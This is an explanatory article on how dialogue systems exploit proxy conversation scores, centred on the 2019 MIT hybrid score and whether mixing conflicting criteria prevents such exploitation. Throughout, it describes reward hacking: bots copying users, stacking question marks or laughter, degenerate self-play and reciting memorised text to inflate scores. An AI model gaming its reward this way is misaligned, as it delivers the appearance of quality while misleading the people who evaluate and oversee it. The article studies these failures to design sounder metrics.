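# Exploitation of conversation scores in dialogue systems, and whether combining conflicting criteria prevents it

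## Conversation scores and how they come to be exploited

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Developers can evaluate systems that book tables or answer billing queries by counting completed tasks. Open-ended systems range from the small chatbots of the 2010s to present-day assistants built on large language models. People want good conversations from them, but no instrument measures conversation quality directly. Developers therefore use a proxy metric, a score that a computer can calculate and that tends to rise as conversations improve.

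When developers train a system to raise that score, the system often learns to do so while the conversation stays the same or gets worse. This is called exploitation of the proxy metric, and it is also common outside dialogue. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of machine-learning systems that surprised their makers. In one, a boat-racing program circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets, repeatedly catching fire, and outscored human players by about 20 percent without finishing the race. In 2019, researchers at MIT proposed a remedy for dialogue systems, a score that combines conflicting components and should be harder to exploit than any one of them.

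Human judges would avoid some of this, but they are slow, expensive and not always consistent. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) note in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that ratings of the same utterance often differ significantly, and that one person's ratings can shift with mood. They still regard people as far more accurate than any automatic metric. But a metric is fast and cheap and produces the same score every time, which matters a great deal to a developer comparing dozens of versions of a model.

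### The main kinds of score

The oldest scores in common use came from machine translation. BLEU, which dates from 2002, compares a system's reply with a reference reply that a person wrote at the same point in the conversation. It takes the share of the reply's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. With equal weights the score is

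BLEU-4 = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^¼

where each P is one of those shares and b is a deduction for short replies. Because the shares multiply, one zero makes the whole score zero unless the user of the metric adds a smoothing constant. That is tolerable in translation, where two good versions of a sentence share many words. In conversation they need not share any. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the case of someone who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down. A model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", makes perfect sense and scores 0.

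Embedding metrics try to compare meanings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a word, and words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The simplest such metric averages the embeddings in the model's reply and in the reference reply, then measures the angle between the two averages. This gives credit for synonyms but introduces other errors. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a person writes that they never felt sadder, and the model replies that it is "just so happy for you". Embedding metrics scored this reply highly, perhaps because the embedding of "happy" is close to that of "welcome", which appears in the reference.

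Learned metrics use trained models instead of a fixed formula. ADEM, an early example, is a neural network that predicts the rating a person would give a reply. USR combines separate models of fluency, relevance and use of background facts, and needs no reference reply. Reward models are also learned metrics. Developers train them to predict human judgements, then use their output as the reward when training a dialogue system.

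Signals from users are even easier to collect. Some metrics use the length of a conversation or the number of upvotes a comment received. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds subtler signals, such as a user asking for a new answer, closing the tab or typing something angry.

In 2016, when many dialogue researchers still reported BLEU, Liu and colleagues tested whether its scores matched human ratings. Volunteers from a computer science department rated five replies to each of 20 Twitter conversations and 20 conversations from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for a version of BLEU that stops at word pairs, 0.34 for BLEU-4 and 0.23 for averaged embeddings. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. The ratings from two random halves of the human judges correlated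 at about 0.95. The sample was small, and only four of the replies scored above a billionth on BLEU-4, so its 0.34 mostly reflects the smoothing constant. The finding nonetheless led researchers to look for better metrics. By 2022, according to Mehri and colleagues, the new metrics correlated moderately with human ratings, but each covered few aspects of conversation and many did worse on unfamiliar data.

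### From measuring a system to training it

A metric's moderate correlation with human judgements is less of a problem if the metric only grades a finished system. The system's training didn't depend on the metric's mistakes, and many of those mistakes average out over a large number of replies. Direct optimisation, or training the system to raise the metric, removes this protection. Lambert distinguishes the result from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Here the model may score just as well on new examples, but the metric doesn't accurately measure what people want.

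The usual method is reinforcement learning. The system in training is a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The policy samples a reply to some message.
2. The metric scores the reply.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become likelier and low-scoring ones rarer.

The policy gets no examples of correct replies, so a reply that scores well because of a quirk in the metric gains probability just as a good reply does. It then appears more often in the next round of samples and gains probability again.

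Most developers add a brake. The KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure) charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the model it started from. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where the KL term is the average, over replies the policy samples, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Suppose the starting model gave some reply a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the policy now gives it 1 in 10. The logarithm of that hundredfold increase is 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the reply forfeits 0.46 points of reward. As Lambert shows, the ideal policy under this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. At the same β, a reply that scores half a point more than another gains on it by a factor of about 150.

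Researchers applied the penalty to dialogue agents well before large language models became popular, and it remains the most common control in 2026. It keeps a policy close to fluent language, but the size of the penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, not on how good a reply is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that in their experiments it worked much like stopping the training early. At a given distance from the starting model, quality was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

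### Goodhart's law and its variants

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause this collapse and often occur together.

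Noise in a metric is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If a metric equals quality plus random error, choosing the replies with the highest scores also selects replies with errors that raised their scores. When a learned metric is used to pick the top reply out of a thousand, part of that reply's lead will come from phrases the metric happens to overrate.

In extremal Goodhart, a metric tracks quality for ordinary replies but not for extreme ones. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers may always have been better in the reward model's training data, so the model scores length highly. The policy then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in other experiments give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

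Causal Goodhart occurs when a score is correlated with a goal, but raising the score doesn't advance the goal. People stay longer in conversations they enjoy, so length is a fair sign of enjoyment. But a chatbot can also lengthen a conversation by withholding the answer until the sixth message, which doesn't make people enjoy it more.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. For example, a supplier whose fee depends on average user ratings could program its chatbot to ask for a rating only after the user has said thank you. Gao and colleagues extend the term to a policy that actively manipulates its own reward model, but they thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this.

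### A worked example, and where it breaks

For the regressional case one can calculate the damage. Suppose that the metric and quality are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and a straight line with even scatter relates them) and that they correlate at 0.7. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The expected quality of a reply is then the correlation times its score:

expected quality = 0.7 × score

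A reply that scores 3 standard deviations above average on the metric, about the best of 740, should be 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 standard deviations above average in quality. The other 0.9 is error that happened to raise its score. The quality of individual replies with this score varies around 2.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the chance that this one is worse than average is roughly 1 in 600.

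This failure is mild because a higher score still predicts a better reply, at 3 standard deviations or at 6, even though the metric overstates how good the reply is. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of imperfect metric avoids the gap, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest of the four variants to beat, by applying Bayes' rule. These positions are compatible, because a developer who knows the correlation can forecast 2.1 instead of 3, but choosing replies by score still partly selects for lucky errors.

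If everything were jointly normal, then, training on a proxy metric would waste effort and never do harm. Gao and colleagues observed something else. They let a large reward model stand in for human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell. For the simplest method, which samples many replies and keeps the best, the curve was close to

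quality = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty weight above). Quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at twice that distance. Regressional Goodhart with normal noise cannot produce such a curve.

Quality can fall as the score rises in two departures from the normal case. The first occurs when very large errors in the score are common enough. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if these errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top-scoring items. Second, the relation between score and quality may change at high scores, which is called extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues expect this to explain most of the fall in their own curves.

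We can reasonably expect bends in conversation, since most of its good qualities are good only in moderation. See, Roller and colleagues (2019) measured several of these qualities in *What makes a good conversation?*. They built a small chatbot with habits they could set by hand, such as how often it asked questions, and produced 28 configurations. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each configuration for six turns and then rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation on a scale from 1 to 4. These are the average ratings after adjustment for harsh and lenient raters, each uncertain by about 0.1.

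| Habit that See and colleagues varied | Level of the habit, and enjoyment at that level |
|---|---|
| Replies that contain a question | 2%: 2.84 · 49%: 2.88 · 66%: 2.99 · 80%: 2.87 · 99.5%: 2.74 |
| Word pairs repeated from the chatbot's own earlier replies | 47%: 2.29 · 20%: 2.54 · 4.6%: 2.82 · 0.75%: 2.93 · 0%: 2.87 |
| Similarity to the partner's last message (embeddings) | −0.09: 2.45 · 0.14: 2.97 · 0.44: 2.83 · 0.67: 2.42 · 0.73: 2.06 |

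Cutting repetition from 47 percent to about the human level of 4.6 percent greatly improved the conversation. Cutting it further made little difference, and the small drop at zero repetition is within the uncertainty.

Enjoyment fell only slightly when the rate of questions rose above 66 percent, and the evidence for that drop is weaker than the peak suggests. See and colleagues had to relax their control on repetition to reach 99.5 percent, so repeated phrases may explain some of the final drop. Crowdworkers also rated how much the chatbot tried to get to know them, and that rating was highest at 99.5 percent. A developer who rewarded apparent interest in the user would therefore have ended up with the least enjoyable of the question settings. A cruder metric would have gone wrong sooner. When the researchers simply raised the probability of question words, the chatbot sometimes produced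 "What???????".

Similarity departs furthest from a straight-line relationship with enjoyment. Enjoyment rises as similarity goes from −0.09 to 0.14, and a straight line through those two points predicts a rating of about 4.3 at 0.73, above the top of the scale. The actual rating was 2.06. At that level, the chatbot answered a question about going for coffee with "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." This was with a block on repeating the partner's word pairs. Without it, the chatbot copied the partner's last message. Copying the user is a degenerate strategy, a trivial way of replying that scores well whatever the conversation is about. See and colleagues set all these levels by hand and never rewarded the chatbot for similarity. If they had, nothing in the reward would have kept similarity from rising past 0.14.

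## The 2019 hybrid conversation score and its claim to resist exploitation

The score from MIT combines similarity to the user's last message with ten other measurements, including laughter, cheerfulness and question marks. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) designed it as a cheap substitute for human judges in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*. They briefly mentioned its resistance to exploitation as a side benefit near the end of the paper.

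They mainly objected to how researchers used human judges. A judge would usually read a few lines of an existing conversation and rate a single reply. One of their own chatbots answered the line "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which looks reasonable. But in a live conversation, the same bot had already apologised twice to a user who felt sad, and it apologised again at the next message. A judge has to talk to a bot for several turns to notice this repetition, which takes time, so the group looked for a way to predict the ratings such a judge would give.

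### Eleven components and a weighted sum

Ghandeharioun and colleagues based the components of their score on findings in psychology that humour helps to create solidarity, that people who match each other's style of language have more stable relationships, and that asking questions is part of active listening. Several of the components use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge.

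| Component | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | A model trained on Twitter gives each of 64 emojis a probability of fitting the text. A weighted sum of the probabilities is high for cheerful text and low for gloomy text. |
| Sentiment coherence | Cosine similarity between the emoji probabilities of the user's message and those of the reply |
| Sentiment transition | Change in the user's sentiment from before a reply to after it |
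| Sentiment min-max | Slope between the lowest and highest sentiment in the user's messages |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's messages |
| Semantic similarity | Cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole message and the whole reply |
| Word coherence (three versions) | Similarity between the word embeddings of message and reply, using averages, extreme values or the closest match for each word |
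| Question score | Whether the reply contains question words, a question mark or both |
| Number of words | Length of the user's messages |

The hybrid score, M_H, is a weighted sum of these components:

M_H = λ₁M₁ + λ₂M₂ + … + λ₁₁M₁₁ + M₀

Each M is a component, each λ is its weight, and M₀ is a constant. Linear regression sets the weights to minimize the squared differences between M_H and the human ratings. Because the components are added together, a large enough gain on one makes up for a loss on another. The formula is also linear, so if similarity has a positive weight, the score keeps rising as similarity passes the moderate level that See and colleagues found to be most enjoyable.

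### From human ratings to self-play

To collect ratings, the group built a website called neural.chat and published its code. Participants, some from MIT and some from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, talked to a bot for at least three turns. They could vote each reply up or down, and afterwards they rated the bot on a seven-point scale for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy.

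The site gathered 566 ratings of 12 bots, between 36 and 56 for each. The bots covered every combination of three network designs, two sets of training conversations (film scripts and casual chat from Reddit) and two training methods. One method also trained the network to keep track of sentiment and meaning.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues then tested whether M_H could predict the ratings of a bot that it had not seen:

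1. They set aside all human conversations with one bot.
2. They fitted the weights to the human conversations with the other 11.
3. They let the set-aside bot talk to itself by feeding each reply back to it as the next message. They generated 100 such conversations of 10 turns.
4. They calculated M_H for each conversation and took the average.

They did this for every bot, then compared the 12 averages with the bots' average human ratings. The correlation was above 0.7 for quality and above 0.8 for empathy. Earlier metrics, including the embedding metrics Liu and colleagues had tested, had correlations below 0.5.

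In self-play there is no user, so each of the bot's turns stands in for the user's message at the next turn. Several components that would otherwise measure a person's reaction therefore measure the bot's own text. For example, a bot talking to itself can type "haha" at any time, not just when something is amusing. Among the 12 bots, those that laughed more and wrote longer sentences in self-play did get better human ratings, but none had been trained to do either.

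### How little 12 bots can show

A correlation across 12 points is very uncertain. Fisher's transformation, the standard way to calculate the uncertainty, turns a correlation of 0.7 into ½ ln(1.7/0.3) = 0.867, with a standard error of 1/√(12 − 3), or one third. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.214 to 1.521, or correlations of 0.21 to 0.91. The true correlation could be weak or very strong. The 566 ratings don't narrow this range much, because they make each bot's average more precise without adding any bots.

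For a correlation of 0.5, the same calculation gives an interval from −0.10 to 0.83, most of which overlaps with the first. M_H's lead is therefore less secure than "above 0.7 against below 0.5" suggests. The overlap doesn't prove that M_H is no better than the older metrics, however. All of them scored the same 12 bots, so a direct comparison would be more precise than two separate intervals.

The bots were also closely related. People rated those trained on Reddit well above those trained on film scripts, and this difference was much clearer than the one between training methods. Ratings did not differ significantly between the three network designs. A score that did little more than distinguish the Reddit bots from the film bots would therefore correlate with the ratings. Holding out one bot at a time doesn't solve this, because closely related bots remain in the data used to set the weights.

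Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found that the weights hardly changed whichever bot was held out. This is some reassurance that the weights were calculated correctly, but each fit used conversations from 11 bots, and any two fits had 10 of those bots in common, so the weights would be expected to be similar.

### The claim and its support

The wording of the claim varies between versions of the paper. In one, Ghandeharioun and colleagues "expect that the hybrid nature of M_H makes it less exploitable". In another, they call it "less susceptible to exploitation" and cite a 2014 textbook chapter by Kalyanmoy Deb on multi-objective optimisation, the search for good compromises between conflicting goals. The chapter can support the general idea that conflicting goals force a compromise, but it was published five years before M_H and so cannot show that laughter, similarity and question marks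 conflict.

No experiment in the paper tests the claim. A test would need one bot trained to raise M_H, another trained to raise a single component, and human ratings of both. The group did not train any of its 12 bots to raise either kind of score.

The components also may not conflict in self-play, although some of them do with a human partner. If a user writes that her dog has died, a reply that matches her mood scores well on sentiment coherence, while a cheerful reply scores well on sentiment. A bot that talks to itself never has to choose between them, because it writes both sides of the conversation.

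Suppose a bot answers everything with "Haha, that's great! How are you?" In self-play each message is identical to the last, so sentiment coherence, semantic similarity and all three versions of word coherence are at their maximum. Each message is also cheerful, contains laughter and asks a question. Only the two components that measure changes in sentiment gain nothing, and the bot could add words to raise the length. No component directly penalises repetition. Whether M_H would rate this bot highly depends on the fitted weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues advise against interpreting those weights individually because several components carry overlapping information, whereas the claim that M_H resists exploitation depends on its components conflicting.

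The 2019 paper acknowledges part of the problem. It warns developers not to optimise single components in self-play, and adds that extreme similarity, or "just asking questions", could backfire by making replies less diverse. The appendix bases this on a comparison of the 12 bots, in which extreme similarity in self-play was associated with worse human ratings, especially for diversity. In conversations with people, however, the 100 best-rated had more similarity between message and reply than the 100 worst-rated. M_H takes its weights from conversations with people and applies them to self-play, where the same component can relate differently to human ratings.

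Some of the bots already gave repetitive, generic replies before any optimisation. When the simplest bot trained on film scripts talked to itself, 19 percent of all pairs of its conversations shared three or more consecutive turns word for word. The group traced this to the bot repeating "what?", "I don't know" and "I'm sorry" over and over. If such a reply scores well, training can raise the score just by making the bot give it more often.

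The warning applies only to bots trained on single components. The claim implies that a bot trained on the whole of M_H would do better, but the group offered no evidence for this.

### The reviewers' objection

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the paper's anonymous reviews. The first reviewer called the self-play evaluation "easily gameable". Since a bot writes the messages that it then answers, it can ask only questions for which it has good answers. It could even ignore the opening message and recite human conversations memorised from its training data. M_H would then rate those human conversations, even though the bot might be unable to hold a conversation with a person.

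Anticipating the objection that honest developers wouldn't build such a bot, the reviewer argued that they could produce one unintentionally, because reinforcement learning, or simply testing many versions against the metric, may find the same weakness. The learned components can also be exploited. In adversarial training, one network produces text and another learns to detect it, and the two improve in alternation. The reviewer compared a learned metric to a detector trained for only one round. A system trained against the metric can look for its weak spots, but the metric isn't updated in response.

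Another reviewer doubted that the results would hold for other bots, and asked how the group could be sure that M_H wouldn't contradict human judgement on them. This objection is separate from gaming, since it applies even if nobody trains on the score. The group had little evidence to answer it, because its 12 bots were closely related.

The meta-reviewer, who weighed the reviews in a summary NeurIPS also published, agreed that the score was gameable but thought the paper still useful. The group had applied M_H only to finished bots, which had no chance to exploit it during training, so the worry "remains theoretical at the moment". Self-play could still be a quick way to detect faults such as excessive repetition, as long as readers knew that the results might be too optimistic. The meta-reviewer asked for these caveats to be discussed and recommended a better set-up, in which every bot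 talks to the same fixed partners.

This is a fair defence of M_H as a measuring instrument, but it doesn't support the claim about exploitation, because there is no evidence that a score resists exploitation until someone has tried to exploit it. The question soon had practical importance, since members of the same group were training chatbots on several of these components in the same year.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues checked for the kind of memorising bot the reviewer described. None of the 1,200 self-play conversations contained three consecutive turns from the training data. Two-turn matches were common only for the simplest network design trained on film scripts, and came from exchanges such as a repeated "what?". This suggests that the bots were not reciting conversations, although they also had no incentive to do so.

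### Later tests of self-play

Li, Weston and Roller (2019) later tested self-play with a different score and other bots in *ACUTE-EVAL*. The bots talked to themselves instead of to people, and human judges compared two conversations side by side and chose the more engaging speaker. Self-play ranked six of the seven bots in the same order as conversations with people did. The seventh, a Hugging Face bot that had won the automatic-metrics part of a 2018 chatbot competition, came fourth when it talked to people but last when it talked to itself, because its self-play quickly degenerated.

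Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, also replaced the judges with a model, which they trained on human ratings of 5,000 replies from self-play by five systems. Its predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.57 for conversations it had not been trained on, and at 0.54 for systems it had not been trained on. These correlations are for single replies, which are harder to predict than a bot's average rating, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.7 for M_H.

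Three years later, *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Kishinami and colleagues, 2022) directly tested the meta-reviewer's suggestion of fixed partners. It ranked 11 bots with a different automatic score and compared the rankings with human ones. For overall quality, the rank correlation was 0.77 when the bots talked to themselves and 0.85 when they talked to 24 fixed partners. Self-play did reasonably well, and fixed partners were probably a little better, though with 11 bots a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

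Sato and colleagues also showed how to manipulate a ranking without training anything. In a third set-up, where the competing bots talk to one another, they included two bots closely related to the one they were targeting. Similar bots tend to repeat themselves when they talk together, and the automatic score penalizes repetition. In 4 of 20 comparisons, a rival that had ranked below the targeted bot rose above it, and the reverse never happened. Using fixed partners prevents this manipulation because a developer cannot choose them.

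In *ChatMatch* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022), bots also talk to one another, in a tournament scored on seven automatic criteria, including fluency, diversity and the number of questions. A bot earns one point for each criterion on which it beats its opponent. The resulting ranking of seven bots agreed with the human ranking on 19 of 21 pairs. Unlike with M_H, the size of a win does not affect the score. A bot that asks a hundred questions gets the same point as one that asks slightly more than its opponent, so an extreme value on one criterion cannot make up for losing the others. Yang and colleagues did not train any bots on the resulting scores.

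These tests mostly measured whether self-play can rank chatbots that make small talk. In *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems* (2023), Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues checked a self-play result for a bot that asks people to donate to charity. One version planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible reply. In self-play, this version had produced more positive sentiment and more intention to donate than the version without planning.

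Thirty students then each talked to one of the two versions. Those who got the planning bot found it friendlier, in line with the self-play result, but were less willing to use it again. The two groups did not differ significantly in their wish to donate, though the study is too small to rule out a modest effect. The planning bot also took an extra 5 to 10 seconds per reply, which may have put people off. Self-play cannot detect an effect of delay, because no person is waiting for the replies.

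### An earlier score fitted to user satisfaction

The method behind M_H was more than 20 years old. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, had proposed a similar mixture for telephone systems that handled tasks such as looking up train times. Their score subtracts the costs of a conversation from its success:

performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

Here κ is the rate at which the system and the user exchange the right information, corrected for chance. Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of corrections. N converts each quantity into standard deviations from its average, so the weights are comparable. The weights come from regression on human ratings, as in M_H.

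Walker and colleagues wrote of "potentially conflicting performance criteria such as robustness and efficiency". In their example, which uses invented data, one system confirms every detail while the other takes more for granted. The careful system succeeds more often (average κ of 0.83 against 0.66) but needs about 50 utterances per conversation against 28. The fitted formula gives a weight of 0.40 to success and 0.78 to avoiding corrections, and the quicker system scores higher, though not significantly. A developer needs weights here because the criteria conflict. Walker and colleagues did not argue that this conflict also protects the score from exploitation, and they cautioned against applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks.

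Walker went on to use such a score as a training reward, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, first published in 2000. The system, called ELVIS, read people their email over the telephone. Regression on training conversations with 73 users produced this formula, again with standardised quantities:

performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

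A rejection is a turn in which ELVIS says it did not understand. Reinforcement learning then used the score to choose between ways of taking the initiative, reading messages and summarising them. Six new users tried the resulting system. Average satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

Training on a fitted mixture therefore seems to have helped, even though the formula explained only 39 percent of the variation in satisfaction and had an obvious flaw. It gave rejections a positive weight, which rewarded the system for failing to understand the user. This probably happened because the recognition score already took rejections into account, so the two components overlapped. ELVIS had little opportunity to exploit the flaw because its designers had written every available strategy, all of the strategies could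 complete the tasks, and it could not change the rules for rejecting an utterance. The rejection rate was 5 percent both before and after training. A chatbot that composes its own replies word by word has far more ways to raise its score.

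## What conflict between criteria does to an optimiser

Whether conflicting components prevent any of those ways of exploiting the score depends on how conflict affects a training algorithm. Ghandeharioun and colleagues limit their claim to "a realistic conversation trajectory" and rely on Deb's textbook chapter for this step. The chapter's subject supplies part of an argument, but the rest has to be filled in, and it holds only under certain conditions.

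### Trade-offs between objectives

Multi-objective optimisation is based on the idea of domination. One solution dominates another if it is no worse on any objective and strictly better on at least one (Deb, 2007, *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization (EMO)*). Solutions that nothing dominates are called Pareto-optimal, and their values on the objectives make up the Pareto front.

In one of Deb's examples, the designer picks a number x and wants both x² and (x − 2)² to be small. The two values are 9 and 1 at x = 3, but 4 and 0 at x = 2, so x = 2 dominates x = 3. Between 0 and 2, any step that lowers one value raises the other, so that whole range is Pareto-optimal.

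Someone still has to pick a point from the range. With a weighted sum, the designer does this by fixing the weights in advance. Deb prefers to find a good spread of Pareto-optimal solutions first and then choose among them. His *A Tutorial on Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization (EMO)* (2005) describes problems with several objectives as "artificially converted into a single-objective problem", and M_H is such a conversion.

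The larger difficulty is that Deb's objectives are things the designer wants, whereas the components of a conversation score are proxies. A bridge designer has to trade some strength for lower cost, but no design gets a high value for strength by being weak. A reply, however, can get a high value for empathy by copying the user. Deb's account explains which compromises are efficient when the objectives are correct. It doesn't cover solutions that do well because an objective is faulty, and such solutions can be Pareto-optimal.

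### How conflict can block an exploit

The argument that the 2019 claim needs is nonetheless easy to state. Under a weighted sum, moving from an ordinary reply to an exploit changes the score by

change in score = λ₁ × ΔM₁ + λ₂ × ΔM₂ + …

where each Δ is the exploit's value on a component minus the ordinary reply's value. The exploit pays only if its weighted gains exceed its weighted losses. Suppose a score has two components, similarity to the user's message and novelty (the share of material in the reply that is new to the conversation). Copying the user's message raises similarity from 0.6 to 1 and lowers novelty from 0.8 to 0. That is a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 0.8, so copying pays only if similarity has more than twice the weight of novelty. A bot trained on similarity alone would learn to copy, and a bot trained on an equal mixture would not.

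So combining criteria can remove an exploit that raises one component at the expense of another, but not one that raises a component and leaves the others unchanged. For instance, adding a question mark to a statement raises M_H's question score and hardly affects its other components. Combination helps only if the components conflict on the exploit itself. Similarity and novelty may conflict in every reply that a person would write and still rise together in some odd reply that only a training algorithm would produce.

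The loss on one criterion also has to be big enough to outweigh the gain on the other. Cosine similarity can fall by 2 at most, from 1 to −1, whereas a count of laughs has no upper limit. If similarity has a weight of 1 and each "ha" a weight of 0.1, 21 "ha"s outweigh the largest possible loss of similarity. A cap on the count would prevent this.

### When the sum favours extremes

Even complete conflict between two components need not lead to a compromise. Let x be the share of a reply that echoes the user and 1 − x the share that is new, and let the two components be

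M₁ = x^p and M₂ = (1 − x)^p

Any increase in x raises M₁ and lowers M₂, so every value of x from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal for any positive p. But M₁ + M₂ behaves quite differently depending on p.

| Share that echoes the user (x) | Sum for p = ½ | Sum for p = 1 | Sum for p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.37 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.37 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

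With p = ½, each component has diminishing returns, and the sum peaks in the middle. With p = 2, returns increase and the sum is lowest in the middle, so training drives the policy to all echo or no echo, depending on which side of the middle it starts. Increasing returns arise in ordinary components, such as one that counts four-word runs shared with the user's message. A copied stretch of four words contains one such run and a stretch of eight contains five, so doubling the copying multiplies the reward by five.

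Changing the weights doesn't help when p = 2. If M₁ has a weight of 0.51 and M₂ has 0.49, the best reply is all echo, and swapping the weights gives a reply with no echo. Deb lists this as a known defect of the weighted sum, which always gives Pareto-optimal solutions but misses those where the front curves inwards. When p = ½, changing the weights moves the peak gradually, but very unequal weights can still put it close to one end. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the best reply is 99 percent echo.

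Other aggregation rules avoid the problem. The minimum of M₁ and M₂ is highest at x = 0.5 for every positive p, and so is their product, because both are 0 at either end. Deb's constraint method maximises one objective while holding the others above a floor. For p = 2, maximising M₁ while keeping M₂ at 0.25 or more gives x = 0.5, and a developer can reach any Pareto-optimal point by choosing the floor. A gate works similarly. Optimisation researchers have long used such rules for fronts of this shape. For example, *A New Scalarization and Numerical Method for Constructing Weak Pareto Front* (Dutta and Kaya, 2011) uses one from the Chebyshev family, which is related to the minimum.

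The score also depends on whether the developer takes the minimum before or after averaging across replies, because a policy can mix different kinds of reply. With p = 2 again, a bot that echoes completely in half its replies and not at all in the rest averages 0.5 on both components. The minimum of those averages is 0.5, twice the score of a bot that writes half-and-half replies every time. If the developer instead takes the minimum for each reply and then averages, the mixed strategy scores 0.

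Conflict between criteria doesn't ensure that the compromise is the one people prefer. In the example, the compromise falls at the midpoint because the formula is symmetric. In the experiment by See and colleagues, people enjoyed conversations most at a similarity of 0.14, so a score whose components balance at 0.5 would still have trained their chatbot to repeat its partner too much.

### Replies that raise every component

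A better aggregation rule does not protect against a reply that exploits several components at once. The next table gives invented values for four replies to the same message. The question component measures how much the reply resembles a question.

| Reply | Similarity | Question | Novelty | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the user's message | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
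| Stock question ("What about you?") | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary good reply | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Copied text with a question mark and a random new word | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

Combining the criteria works as its supporters hope for the first three replies. Similarity alone would favour the copy, and the question component alone would favour the stock question, but all three rules rank the ordinary reply above both. However, all three also rank the doctored copy above the ordinary reply.

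A developer might give novelty more weight, since it is the only component on which the ordinary reply scores higher. With the other two weights at 1, this would work only if novelty's weight were above 4.5. But a string of random words with a question mark, which might score 0 for similarity and 1 for each of the others, beats the ordinary reply under the sum at any positive weight for novelty. The minimum and the product have an advantage here because both give that string 0.

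They have no such advantage if the policy adds a second random word to the copied text. Suppose the values become 0.8, 1 and 0.85. This reply now scores higher than the ordinary one on every component, so no rule under which raising a component never lowers the overall score will rank the ordinary reply above it. Such rules include sums with positive weights, minimums, products and gates. An algorithm that traced the Pareto front accurately would discard the ordinary reply because it is dominated.

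Adding a component on which the exploit scores badly can help, and the choice of rule then matters again. Say the developer adds a measure of fluency that gives the doctored copy 0.2 and the ordinary reply 0.9. The doctored copy still scores higher under an equal-weight sum, by 2.85 to 2.7. But the ordinary reply now scores higher under the minimum, by 0.4 to 0.2, and under the product, by 0.17 to 0.14.

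A drawback of minimums and products is that they make every component compulsory. If a reply without a question scores 0 on the question component, either rule gives it 0 overall, even if the reply is otherwise good. Training would then push the system to ask a question in every reply, although See and colleagues found that people were happiest with a bot that asked one in about two thirds of its replies. One badly designed component can spoil a minimum, but it might do little harm in a sum if its weight is modest. A gate avoids some of these problems because the developer can apply it only to qualities that every reply should have, such as fluency.

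### Qualities left out of the score

Even if every component is measured perfectly, the score can still go wrong because it leaves something out. For example, none of the components of M_H concerns truth.

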